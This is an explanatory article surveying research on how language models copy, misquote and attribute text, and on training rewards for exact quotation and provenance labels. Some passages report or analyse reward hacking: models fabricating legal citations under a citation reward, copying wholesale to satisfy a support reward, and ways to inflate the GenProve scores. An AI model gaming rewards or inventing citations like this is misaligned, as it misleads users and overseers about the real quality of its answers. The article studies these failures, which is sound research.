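The way models copy might explain why a model would reword a sentence in its context, which weak memory can't explain. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers contains components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. A head "attends to" the tokens it takes most of its information from.

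Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy text from earlier in the context. Suppose the context contains the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just written "w" again. An induction head attends to the "ax" that followed the first "w" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Repeating this step reproduces a text token by token.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head, which carries over a whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, and the familiar kind token induction heads. They studied four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

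To find the concept heads, they wrote prompts with a string of random tokens followed by a word or name such as "waxwing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens and the word's first token, "w". The researchers next replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They ran this scrambled prompt again but gave a single head, at the position just before "w", the output it had produced on the intact prompt. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the word's second token, *c*₂, averaged over 1,024 words and names:

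score(*h*) = average of [*P*(*c*₂ with head *h* restored) − *P*(*c*₂ without it)]

A head that makes "ax" more likely from a position before "w" must carry information about more than the next token. To score token heads, the researchers replaced words with random tokens and measured how much each head raised the likelihood of the next token. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first token, "window", and its concept heads to the last, "ane". Earlier studies had found that models tend to store the meaning of a word at its final token.

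Another experiment showed that concept heads carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' output while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

### Disabling each route

Ablation means disabling part of a model to find out what it contributes. Feucht and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their output with their average output on unrelated text, then had the model complete lists of ten words. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

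| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |

Either route alone can copy ordinary words, but only token heads can copy nonsense, because nonsense has no meaning to carry over. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

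The researchers also asked models to copy whole sentences with the top 32 token heads disabled, about 3% of the heads in Llama-2-7b. The intact model exactly copied a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. The altered model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", dropped "not without pleasure", and moved the poet's "fiery orb" earlier in the sentence. Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a four-line loop of computer code as a single line.

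Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", having understood roughly what the word meant without recognizing its letters.

The altered copy of Nabokov's sentence looks much like Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's remark. The experiment shows that a model can produce a fluent near-copy when its verbatim route is weak, but not that Perplexity's model went wrong in this way, since nobody had disabled anything in it. A more direct test would record both kinds of head in an intact model while it misquotes a text in its context. If the token heads contribute less at the reworded phrases than at the exact ones, this explanation becomes much more plausible. The sentence copies are only examples and don't measure how often rewording occurs, and the researchers chose to disable 32 heads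 because that number caused rewording without stopping the copying.

### Later work and larger models

Disabling selected attention heads can leave part of a mechanism in place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts 128 random tokens the second time they appear. The five heads the researchers had identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of this gain. A larger group of components accounted for nearly all of it, though disabling most of them one at a time had almost no effect. Some verbatim copying may therefore have survived in Feucht and colleagues' altered models.

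*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated copying component. They copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size. The rest of the network developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, because the new component did most of the copying. Designers can therefore make verbatim copying more reliable, but such a model still needs to use the copying component whenever it opens quotation marks.

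Results from small open models may not hold for the large models behind public assistants. The four that Feucht and colleagues studied were also base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Assistant training could change when a model copies and when it rewords. Claude Opus 5 and several other models copied clinical guidelines almost perfectly when told to quote, so they can clearly copy verbatim. If such a model rewords a quotation in a news summary, it is more likely that it was not copying at that point than that it was unable to.

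### Whether a model can tell that it is reciting

A separate route for verbatim copying doesn't let a model report which route produced a sentence. Token heads affect the next word, but the ablation experiments don't show that they also affect whether the model adds quotation marks.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could distinguish their own words from words they were given. In some trials, a model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to invent the second. In both cases, it then had to say where the second word had come from.

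When asked where a word came from straight after it appeared, the models recognised their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about half to 100%, and many of the errors began with miscopying. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, failed to repeat the supplied word in 63.2% of trials when it had to do every step in one reply. If a model replaces a supplied word with its own, it is no longer clear what the right answer is about where the word came from.

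The researchers then had the models go through a list of words before asking about any of them. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most of them could barely tell the two apart and tended to answer that a word had been supplied, though Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. This bias is the more harmful one for quotation, because a model that mistakes its own wording for a source's may put it in quotation marks. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. However, the test used only single words, and the researchers kept the software's default limit on context length, so some early words may have fallen outside the model's context.

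*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some larger models could distinguish their own output from text that researchers had inserted into the replies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best across the experiments, but the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable".

Neither study concerns training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They gave nine open models Wikipedia passages that the models had probably seen in training and others that they supposedly had not. They ran each model with and without the passage and compared its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random seen passage above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing hidden states scored 0.71 to 0.95, while checks based on how predictable the text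 was scored at most 0.60.

This suggests that a model's internal state may contain signs of earlier exposure that don't appear in its output. But the "unseen" passages date from after February 2018 and the models came out in 2024, so the models may well have been trained on them. The method might partly be detecting the text's age. It did no better than guessing on another collection of passages. Yu and colleagues also stress that it can't show whether any particular answer came from memory or from the context.

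Asking a model whether it remembers a paper is no substitute for testing whether it can reproduce what the paper says. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size each had found. It reported recalling 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published one, on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The model may have recognised the papers' titles or topics without having learned their numbers.

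## Training models to quote exactly

Most recent models can copy a sentence exactly when a prompt tells them to. Training could make them do it without being told, but few researchers have worked on this. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence and found that 13% dealt with quoting. In 45% of the papers, researchers trained a model, usually on examples of good answers and less often by reinforcement learning. The survey searched for papers in February 2025, and several groups have since made exact copying part of a reward.

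### Forced quotations and human judges

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that could not produce false quotations. It was built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the model text from the results. The model then writes a claim, a page title and a quotation from that page, in a fixed format. While the model writes the quotation, a program blocks every token that would depart from the page's text.

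The block guarantees the wording but not the choice of passage. Menick and colleagues first tried it on Gopher with a few examples in the prompt and no further training. Human raters accepted 20.7% of its answers to a set of explanatory questions. They accepted 42.1% when a program, rather than the model, picked the sentences most similar to the answer, although that version also had eight attempts at each question.

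The researchers collected about 5,000 of Gopher's own answers that raters had judged both plausible and supported. Plausible meant that the answer was a reasonable reply, and supported meant that the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. After a short round of training on these examples, the model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time, even with the block switched off.

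Raters also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a smaller model on 33,242 of these pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. They used this reward model to supply the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Training and selection | Short factual questions (115) | Explanatory questions (121) |
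|---|---|---|
| Approved examples only, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Approved examples only, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanatory) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did, but with so few questions, the difference between 80.0% and 74.8% could be chance. Human-written reference answers scored 83.5% on the factual questions.

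GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best answer's predicted score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, raters accepted more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations.

Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false. When they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and accurately quoted the company's slogan. Few web pages deny that the drink makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little else to use.

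The reward model also received only the quotation, without the surrounding page, so it could not penalise quotations taken out of context. For example, Frederick Price was speaking in the voice of an imaginary man when he mentioned a 25-room mansion, but the quotation alone would have looked like excellent evidence of Price's own wealth.

### Preferring answers that copy more

Training GopherCite took tens of thousands of human judgements. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025; not the team that ran the clinical guideline test) replaced those judgements with a program. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to answer from memory in words that occur in Wikipedia, so that a program can confirm their source.

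The program slides a window of 25 characters along the answer, one character at a time, and checks whether each string occurs in the trusted corpus:

QUIP-Score = (25-character strings in the answer that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all 25-character strings in the answer)

Searching all of Wikipedia for every string would be slow, so the program uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings a corpus contains. To build one, a computer puts each string in the corpus through several formulas, each of which gives a position in a long row of switches, and turns on the switches at those positions. To check a new string, it applies the same formulas. If any of the switches at the resulting positions is off, the string is not in the corpus. If all are on, it almost certainly is, though other strings may have turned them on by chance.

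The score measures how much text is copied and is not very sensitive to small errors. A copied sentence of 100 characters contains 76 windows of 25 characters each. One wrong digit in the middle stops 25 of them from matching, so the sentence still scores 51/76, or 67%. A long name also counts as quoting. "National Basketball Association" has 31 characters and therefore contains seven windows.

For training, Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions typed into Google and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write several answers to each. The program ranked the answers by score and looked for two of similar length with clearly different scores. In one pair, both answers correctly said that the quiz show *Jeopardy!* is older than *Wheel of Fortune*, but the preferred answer scored 31.4% and the rejected one 2.0%.

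The model then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a question *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the researchers choose. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

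After training, the model quoted much more, even on questions from a source that the training had not used. It also quoted more than the original model did when researchers sampled 32 answers and kept the one that copied most.

| QUIP-Score (%) | Original model | Best of 32 answers | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Explanatory questions from Reddit | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
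| Continuing a Wikipedia passage (separately trained model) | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

Answer quality hardly changed on automatic measures. Word overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4% to 24.2% on the Google questions and fell from 18.8% to 18.3% on the Reddit ones. Scores on four tests of general ability dropped by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wikipedia's reliability. The trained model also seemed more likely to decline to answer, but this probably explains only part of the gain, because the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 46.6% to 51.5%.

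None of this trains the model to use quotation marks. When asked who has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. It added, in Wikipedia's words but without quotation marks, that he "has won the award a record six times". A reader without the program cannot tell which words are borrowed, and NPR made the same complaint about Perplexity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not favour a few long quotations over many short ones, so a sentence spliced together from several articles could score well.

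Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, also used DPO to increase copying, but from a document in the model's context. They measured both how much of an answer consists of copied fragments and how long the fragments are:

coverage = (sum of fragment lengths) ÷ (answer length)

density = (sum of squared fragment lengths) ÷ (answer length)

A 40-word answer copied in one piece has a coverage of 1 and a density of 40. If the answer is instead made of ten separate four-word fragments, its coverage is still 1 but its density is 4. Long and colleagues also filtered the training answers for relevance and fluency.

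Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy on the FaithEval test after training on 365 samples, against 80.2% for a rival method trained on 18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because 241 of its samples came from FaithEval, though not from the questions used for testing. The test's documents contain deliberately false statements, and the model gets a point for repeating them. This scoring is useful if the document is the authority, but an answer can be supported by the document without being true, as Menick and colleagues described.

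### Training for precise citations

Other researchers train models to match each statement to a short passage, whether or not the answer quotes it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) does this for agents that search the web and write reports. Its citation reward is weighted 60% to content and 40% to format. To score content, a judge model compares each cited statement with the snippet it cites. The judge may give the top rating if the snippet supports "most information" in the statement and the two are "almost identical". Supporting most of the statement is a looser standard than in the clinical test, where the evidence had to support every point. The "almost identical" condition favours near-copies, so a reworded sentence might score higher than a sound inference, and the reward doesn't require quotation marks around a copied sentence.

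A study of regulatory documents, *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026), trains on the quotations themselves. It adds a second term to the DPO loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct quotation for a given passage:

total loss = DPO loss + 0.5 × evidence loss

Because the target is a particular quotation, the model gains nothing by copying some other sentence. The evaluation is less strict than the training. It accepts quotations that are verbatim or close enough in meaning, so its results don't show how often the model quotes exactly.

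### Exact match as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program can check whether the quotations in every practice answer match the source word for word. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check in CARE, a method for answering questions about a supplied document. As the model reasons, it puts facts from the document between special tags. It first learns this format from examples with labelled evidence. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, the right format and accurate copying. The model gets the copying reward only if it uses the tags and all the text between them appears in the document.

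Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1 8B's score rose from 44.5 to 59.8 and Qwen2.5 14B's from 51.6 to 61.6. These scores measure final answers after the whole training programme, so they do not show how much the copying reward contributed. The tags work rather like quotation marks, but while the model loses the copying reward for tagging words that are not in the document, it does not lose it for copying words without tagging them.

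Wang and colleagues call their check a "rather loose constraint" because any text from the document satisfies it. *EAGER* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains models to list the events in a text, along with the word that signals each event and the people or things involved. Part of its reward is the average of the share of signal words that appear verbatim in the text and the share of participants that do. A model that copies the word "attacked" but assigns the wrong event type loses nothing on this part of the reward.

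The two rewards also treat partly correct answers differently. CARE withholds the copying reward if a single span is inexact, whereas EAGER gives a reward in proportion to how much of the answer is correct. A proportional reward gives the model credit for gradual improvement, but it would be easy to exploit if applied to quotations. Adding nine exact but trivial quotations to an answer whose only quotation is false would raise its score from 0% to 90%.

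Some matching rules would reward altered quotations. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions and cite clues for them, accepts a similarity of 0.85 in ambiguous cases. At that threshold, about 15 characters in every 100 can be wrong.

The program must also distinguish the source text from the model's own writing. A search agent's record contains both, so a program that checks quotations against the whole record might accept a "quotation" of something the model wrote earlier. *SEEDS* (2026), which rewards an agent for opening useful documents, prevents this by using only the text that the search environment inserted.

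### A true but unhelpful quotation

Suppose a model in training answers the question "How wide is Ganymede?" four times. Every answer gives the correct figure, 5,268 km, but the quotations differ. CARE's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the table, "match" is 1 if the quoted words occur in the named source, and "support" is 1 if they establish the width. The last three columns show the advantage under three possible rewards.

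| Quotation in the answer | Match | Support | Match only | Support only | Match × support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Cosmos: "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| NASA: "Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Cool Cosmos: "Ganymede measures 5,268 km across" | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

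Training that rewards only matching encourages the useless NASA quotation as much as the useful one, and training that rewards only support encourages the altered quotation. When the two scores are multiplied, only the useful, exact quotation has a positive advantage.

A matching reward also stops working once the model copies well, because when all four quotations match, all four answers earn the average reward. Claude Opus 5 had already reached that point in the clinical test.

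The combined reward depends on a judge model to assess support. *GRACE* (2026) instead compares the model's evidence with a passage already known to be right. Its score depends on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, so the NASA quotation would score low. But a slightly altered copy of the right passage would score almost as high as an exact one, and someone has to supply the right passages.

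*LongR* (2026) rewards a quotation according to how much more predictable it becomes when the model has the document. In one example, a common-sense sentence scored 0.38 and a passage containing a random code scored 0.91. The reward might favour any rare string, so the researchers put two codes in the document and asked for one at a time. The reward generally ranked the passage with the requested code higher.

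### When copying takes over

A model rewarded for supported sentences can take a shortcut by copying, because a copied sentence is almost always supported. In samples from several models, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that sentences the models composed were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a support reward, it copied more and nearly stopped writing its own sentences. An answer made entirely of quotations is accurate, but it leaves the reader to combine the material, much like a page of search results. The researchers tried two penalties to prevent this copying, including one for drifting too far from the original model, but in most cases the model learned another shortcut. The paper's own method gives credit for sentences that the model composes.

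Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, had a similar problem with the reasoning that models write before they answer. They rewarded correct answers and measured what share of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also occurred in the source text, separately for the key evidence and for everything else:

reward = correct answer (1 or 0) + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with other text

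On long documents, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 70.2 when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Adding only the bonus for key evidence lowered its average to 61.9, but adding both the bonus and the penalty raised it to 74.8. With the bonus alone, a larger model wrote twice as much reasoning on one test and copied slightly more. The experiment did not involve quotation marks, but it suggests that a reward for relevant quotations should come with a penalty for irrelevant ones.

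A reward for exact text needs some limit on length, because a model could otherwise ramble until it happened on the right words. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model earns a reward for producing a film quotation from memory, and the reward shrinks as the output grows. An output that qualifies still earns at least half the full reward, which leaves some room for rambling.

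The results can be worse if the reward checks only that something looks like a citation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations, which rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. A program found 12 case names in the trained model's answers to 84 questions, and all of them passed a check of their structure. One, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program shortened some names, so a few of the strange ones may be real.

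Ordinary assistant training may have a similar effect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before assistant training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the untrained ones. The trained models' answers scored higher 86% of the time under a scoring model based only on the surface of the citations, because they cited more. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

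### Training models not to recite

Developers also have reasons to discourage exact copying, because a model that recites its training data can infringe copyright or reveal private information. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) examined how training models not to copy affects quotation.

ParaPO is almost the reverse of Quote-Tuning. The researchers gave a model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. They had another model paraphrase these passages, then used DPO to train the first model to prefer each paraphrase to the original.

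They measured recitation with the usual continuation test. To test quotation, they asked the models for the openings of named books and for named poems, all in the public domain. Tulu 3, in the table, is an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Web passages recited (%) | Book passages recited (%) | Books and poems recalled on request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 26.5 |
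| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 27.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying not allowed | 7.6 | 0.6 | 10.5 |

Basic ParaPO removed most of the model's ability to recall famous texts, but a switchable version preserved it. To train that version, the researchers put "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the model's standing instructions and reversed the preferred answer when copying was allowed. They also mixed in ordinary preference data; without it, recall reached only 21.0% with copying allowed. Tulu 3 without ParaPO training responded less well to instructions. Telling it not to recite lowered recall from 28.0% to 17.3% but web recitation only from 19.9% to 16.0%.

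The table also shows that a model can recite less without becoming worse at quoting. After the training that turned Llama into Tulu 3, the model almost stopped reciting book passages, yet recall on request rose slightly. Perhaps an assistant is less likely to continue a passage that a user pastes in but still responds to a direct request for a poem. The ParaPO switch is cruder because it applies to the whole conversation, while a news summary needs exact words inside quotation marks and original wording everywhere else.

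Even the 27.5% figure can include inexact quotations, because Chen and colleagues counted a text as recalled if the first 50 words of the answer shared more than half their wording, in the same order, with the original. An answer with 20 wrong words could pass. Users in this test asked for the text itself, so a paraphrase presented as the poem would be a false quotation even without quotation marks.

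The ParaPO training pairs contain no source document. All these tests concern memory, so they don't show whether a model that learns to avoid memorised wording also becomes more likely to reword a document in its context. Researchers could find out by running the clinical guideline test on the same model before and after ParaPO.

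## Training models to label quotation, paraphrase and inference

A reward for exact matches applies only to words inside quotation marks. Most of an answer is usually paraphrase, summary and conclusions, and researchers have also tried to make models label how each of these relates to its source. In one project, models labelled existing text. In a later project, which shares an author and most of its labels with the first, researchers trained a model to label its own answers as it wrote them.

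### Labelling finished text

In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models a text together with its source documents. For each sentence of the text, the models had to list the source sentences it came from and label each link as quotation, compression, inference or other. "Other" was mainly for sentences that negate the source. One sentence could have several links with different labels.

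The texts were existing answers and summaries in English and Chinese, based on news, reports, research papers, meetings and dialogues. Three search programs proposed source sentences, and GPT-4o chose among them and labelled the links. Eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours correcting the results for 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences. Annotators agreed only moderately on the labels. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several annotators, ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 across four subsets of the data.

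Zhu and colleagues tested eleven models, first with the whole source and then with a shortlist of candidate sentences. The shortlist helped almost every model and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score from 9.6 to 51.2. The table shows some of the results with the shortlist. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's links that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct links it found.

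| Model | F1 for source sentences | F1 for relation labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Kimi | 62.3 | 34.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.0 | 28.1 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 28.2 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.6 | 20.8 | 31.0 |

Results for each label are available only for GPT-4o, as counts of how it labelled the source sentences it found. With the shortlist, it labelled 299 of 672 inferences correctly (44%) and mislabelled 311 as compression (46%). It also mislabelled 533 quotations as compression, and it correctly labelled 7 of the 28 "other" links.

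The two common errors are labeling an inference as a paraphrase and labeling a quotation as a paraphrase. The first is more serious because it credits the source with a claim it does not contain, while the second only hides the borrowed wording.

Some of these errors may come from the definitions. The paper's main text classes paraphrase as compression, but the annotators' guidelines class it as quotation, and the models' prompt didn't mention it. A model that labeled a paraphrase as compression could therefore be marked wrong even though its label matched the main text. The guidelines also class "expansion" as inference, even though an expanded sentence may add details that don't follow from the source.

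### Labels written with the answer

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to produce the labels while it writes. After each sentence of its answer, the model adds a tag with one or more triples. Each triple gives a document number, the number of a sentence in that document, and the label Quotation, Compression or Inference. The researchers dropped the label "other" because it was rare and too vague to train on.

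The ReFInE dataset starts from a public collection of questions with source documents and long answers. GPT-4o linked each answer sentence to source sentences and labelled the links. Three annotators removed or repaired faulty items, and three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the labels were correct. The final dataset has 12,540 items for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. An average answer has four tags with about two triples each, and Quotation is the most common label in all three parts.

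Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the first part, which taught it the format. They then trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, using a two-term reward.

The first term compares the wording of the answer with a reference answer. For each sentence *t* in the model's answer, a program finds the reference sentence *t*′ with the closest meaning, measured by cosine similarity:

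wording score of *t* = ROUGE-L(*t*, *t*′) if the similarity is at least 0.45, otherwise 0

ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The first reward term is the average ROUGE-L score of the sentences the model wrote.

The second term compares the triples. This time the program starts from each reference sentence and finds the closest sentence in the model's answer. If *P* is the set of triples on the model's sentence and *P*′ the set on the reference sentence, then:

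precision = (triples in both sets) ÷ (triples in *P*)

recall = (triples in both sets) ÷ (triples in *P*′)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 counts as 0 if the similarity of the two sentences is below 0.50. The second reward term is the average F1 over the reference sentences, and the total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = *α* × (average wording score) + *β* × (average F1)

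### One right triple and one wrong label

Suppose the reference answer is the single sentence "No moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km". Its two triples point to the NASA sentence and the Cool Cosmos sentence, both labelled Inference. A model writes the same sentence and cites both sources, but labels the Cool Cosmos citation Quotation. A triple counts only if all three parts are right, so only one of the model's two triples matches and the F1 is 0.50. The table compares this with other tags the model could have written.

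| Triples in the model's tag | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, Inference; Cool Cosmos, Quotation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| NASA, Inference; an unrelated page, Inference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| NASA, Inference | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| NASA, Inference; Cool Cosmos, Inference; Cool Cosmos, Quotation | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |

A wrong label on the right sentence lowers the F1 score as much as citing an irrelevant page. The model would score higher if it left out the second source, although that would hide half of the evidence, and higher still if it listed that source twice with different labels. If the model is choosing between two labels and its preferred one has a probability *p* of being right, giving only that label scores 0.5 + 0.5*p* on average. Giving both scores 0.80, which is higher whenever *p* is below 0.6. The prompt specifies one label per triple, but the F1 formula allows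 two triples for the same sentence.

### Results by label

GenProve, which has 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 51.21 on the test items. The best of 14 other models, GLM-4.5, had an F1 of 44.55 with 355 billion parameters. A judge model also graded the text of each answer, the triples overall and the use of each label on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | F1 | Text | Quotation | Compression | Inference | Average grade |
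|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.21 | 3.98 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 | 3.14 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.55 | 4.29 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 2.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.92 | 4.24 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.53 | 4.02 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5 | 17.88 | 4.14 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 | 2.23 |

The average also includes the grade for the triples overall. Training improved the use of every label, but even GenProve scored poorly on inference. The grades for the less common labels are low partly because a model gets 0 for a label if the reference uses it and the model does not.

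The comparison favours GenProve, because it had trained on thousands of answers labelled by the same process as the test. The other models had only a prompt with definitions and one example. Part of GenProve's lead may therefore come from learning ReFInE's labelling conventions.

GPT-5's results suggest that the F1 penalises some good evidence. GPT-5 ranked twelfth of the fifteen models on F1, but its triples ranked third, behind GenProve and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when three people graded 200 items. If two documents contain the same fact, a model that cites the one missing from the reference answer gets no credit. The judge's average grades, however, followed the human ones closely across all the models (a correlation of 0.94).

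GenProve usually finds the right document, so most of its errors are in the sentence or the label. When Wei and colleagues scored only the document in each triple, its F1 was 92.43.

### What each reward contributed

The researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each part did. BLEU and METEOR in the table both compare an answer's wording with the reference, but METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference the answer covers.

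| Version | F1 | BLEU | METEOR | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 51.21 | 42.22 | 59.39 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.48 | 41.82 | 59.96 | 2.62 |
| Without the reward for triples | 24.67 | 11.94 | 25.06 | 2.20 |
| Without the reward for wording | 60.32 | 24.60 | 54.97 | 2.71 |

Fine-tuning raised the F1 from 32.53 to 50.48. Reinforcement learning then added less than a point to the F1 but raised the average grade by 0.52. The text probably did not improve much, since BLEU and METEOR hardly changed. More likely, the model began to use the rarer labels more often. That would raise its grades a lot, because a missing label scores 0, but would barely affect an F1 that mostly reflects quotations. The reinforcement learning items also contain a larger share of inferences and compressions than the test does. A breakdown by label for the fine-tuned model would settle the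 question, but the published comparison does not include one.

Removing the reward for wording raised the F1 to 60.32, well above the full model's, but moved the answers away from the reference. Removing the reward for triples moved the answers even further from the reference, although training then rewarded only their wording.

The formulas may explain these results. The wording score is an average over the sentences the model writes, so a model can raise it by writing one safe sentence and stopping, which is consistent with the steep fall in METEOR. The F1 is an average over the reference sentences, so extra sentences don't lower it. This is consistent with a version whose BLEU falls sharply while METEOR holds up. Each reward seems to limit the shortcut that the other allows. The lengths of the answers could confirm this.

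### What the labels do not tell a reader

A sentence tagged "Quotation" may not match the source word for word. The task definition applies the label to a sentence that "copies or closely paraphrases" the source, and the experts accepted changes of tense and word order. No program compares the sentence with the source, so an altered quotation can earn the full reward.

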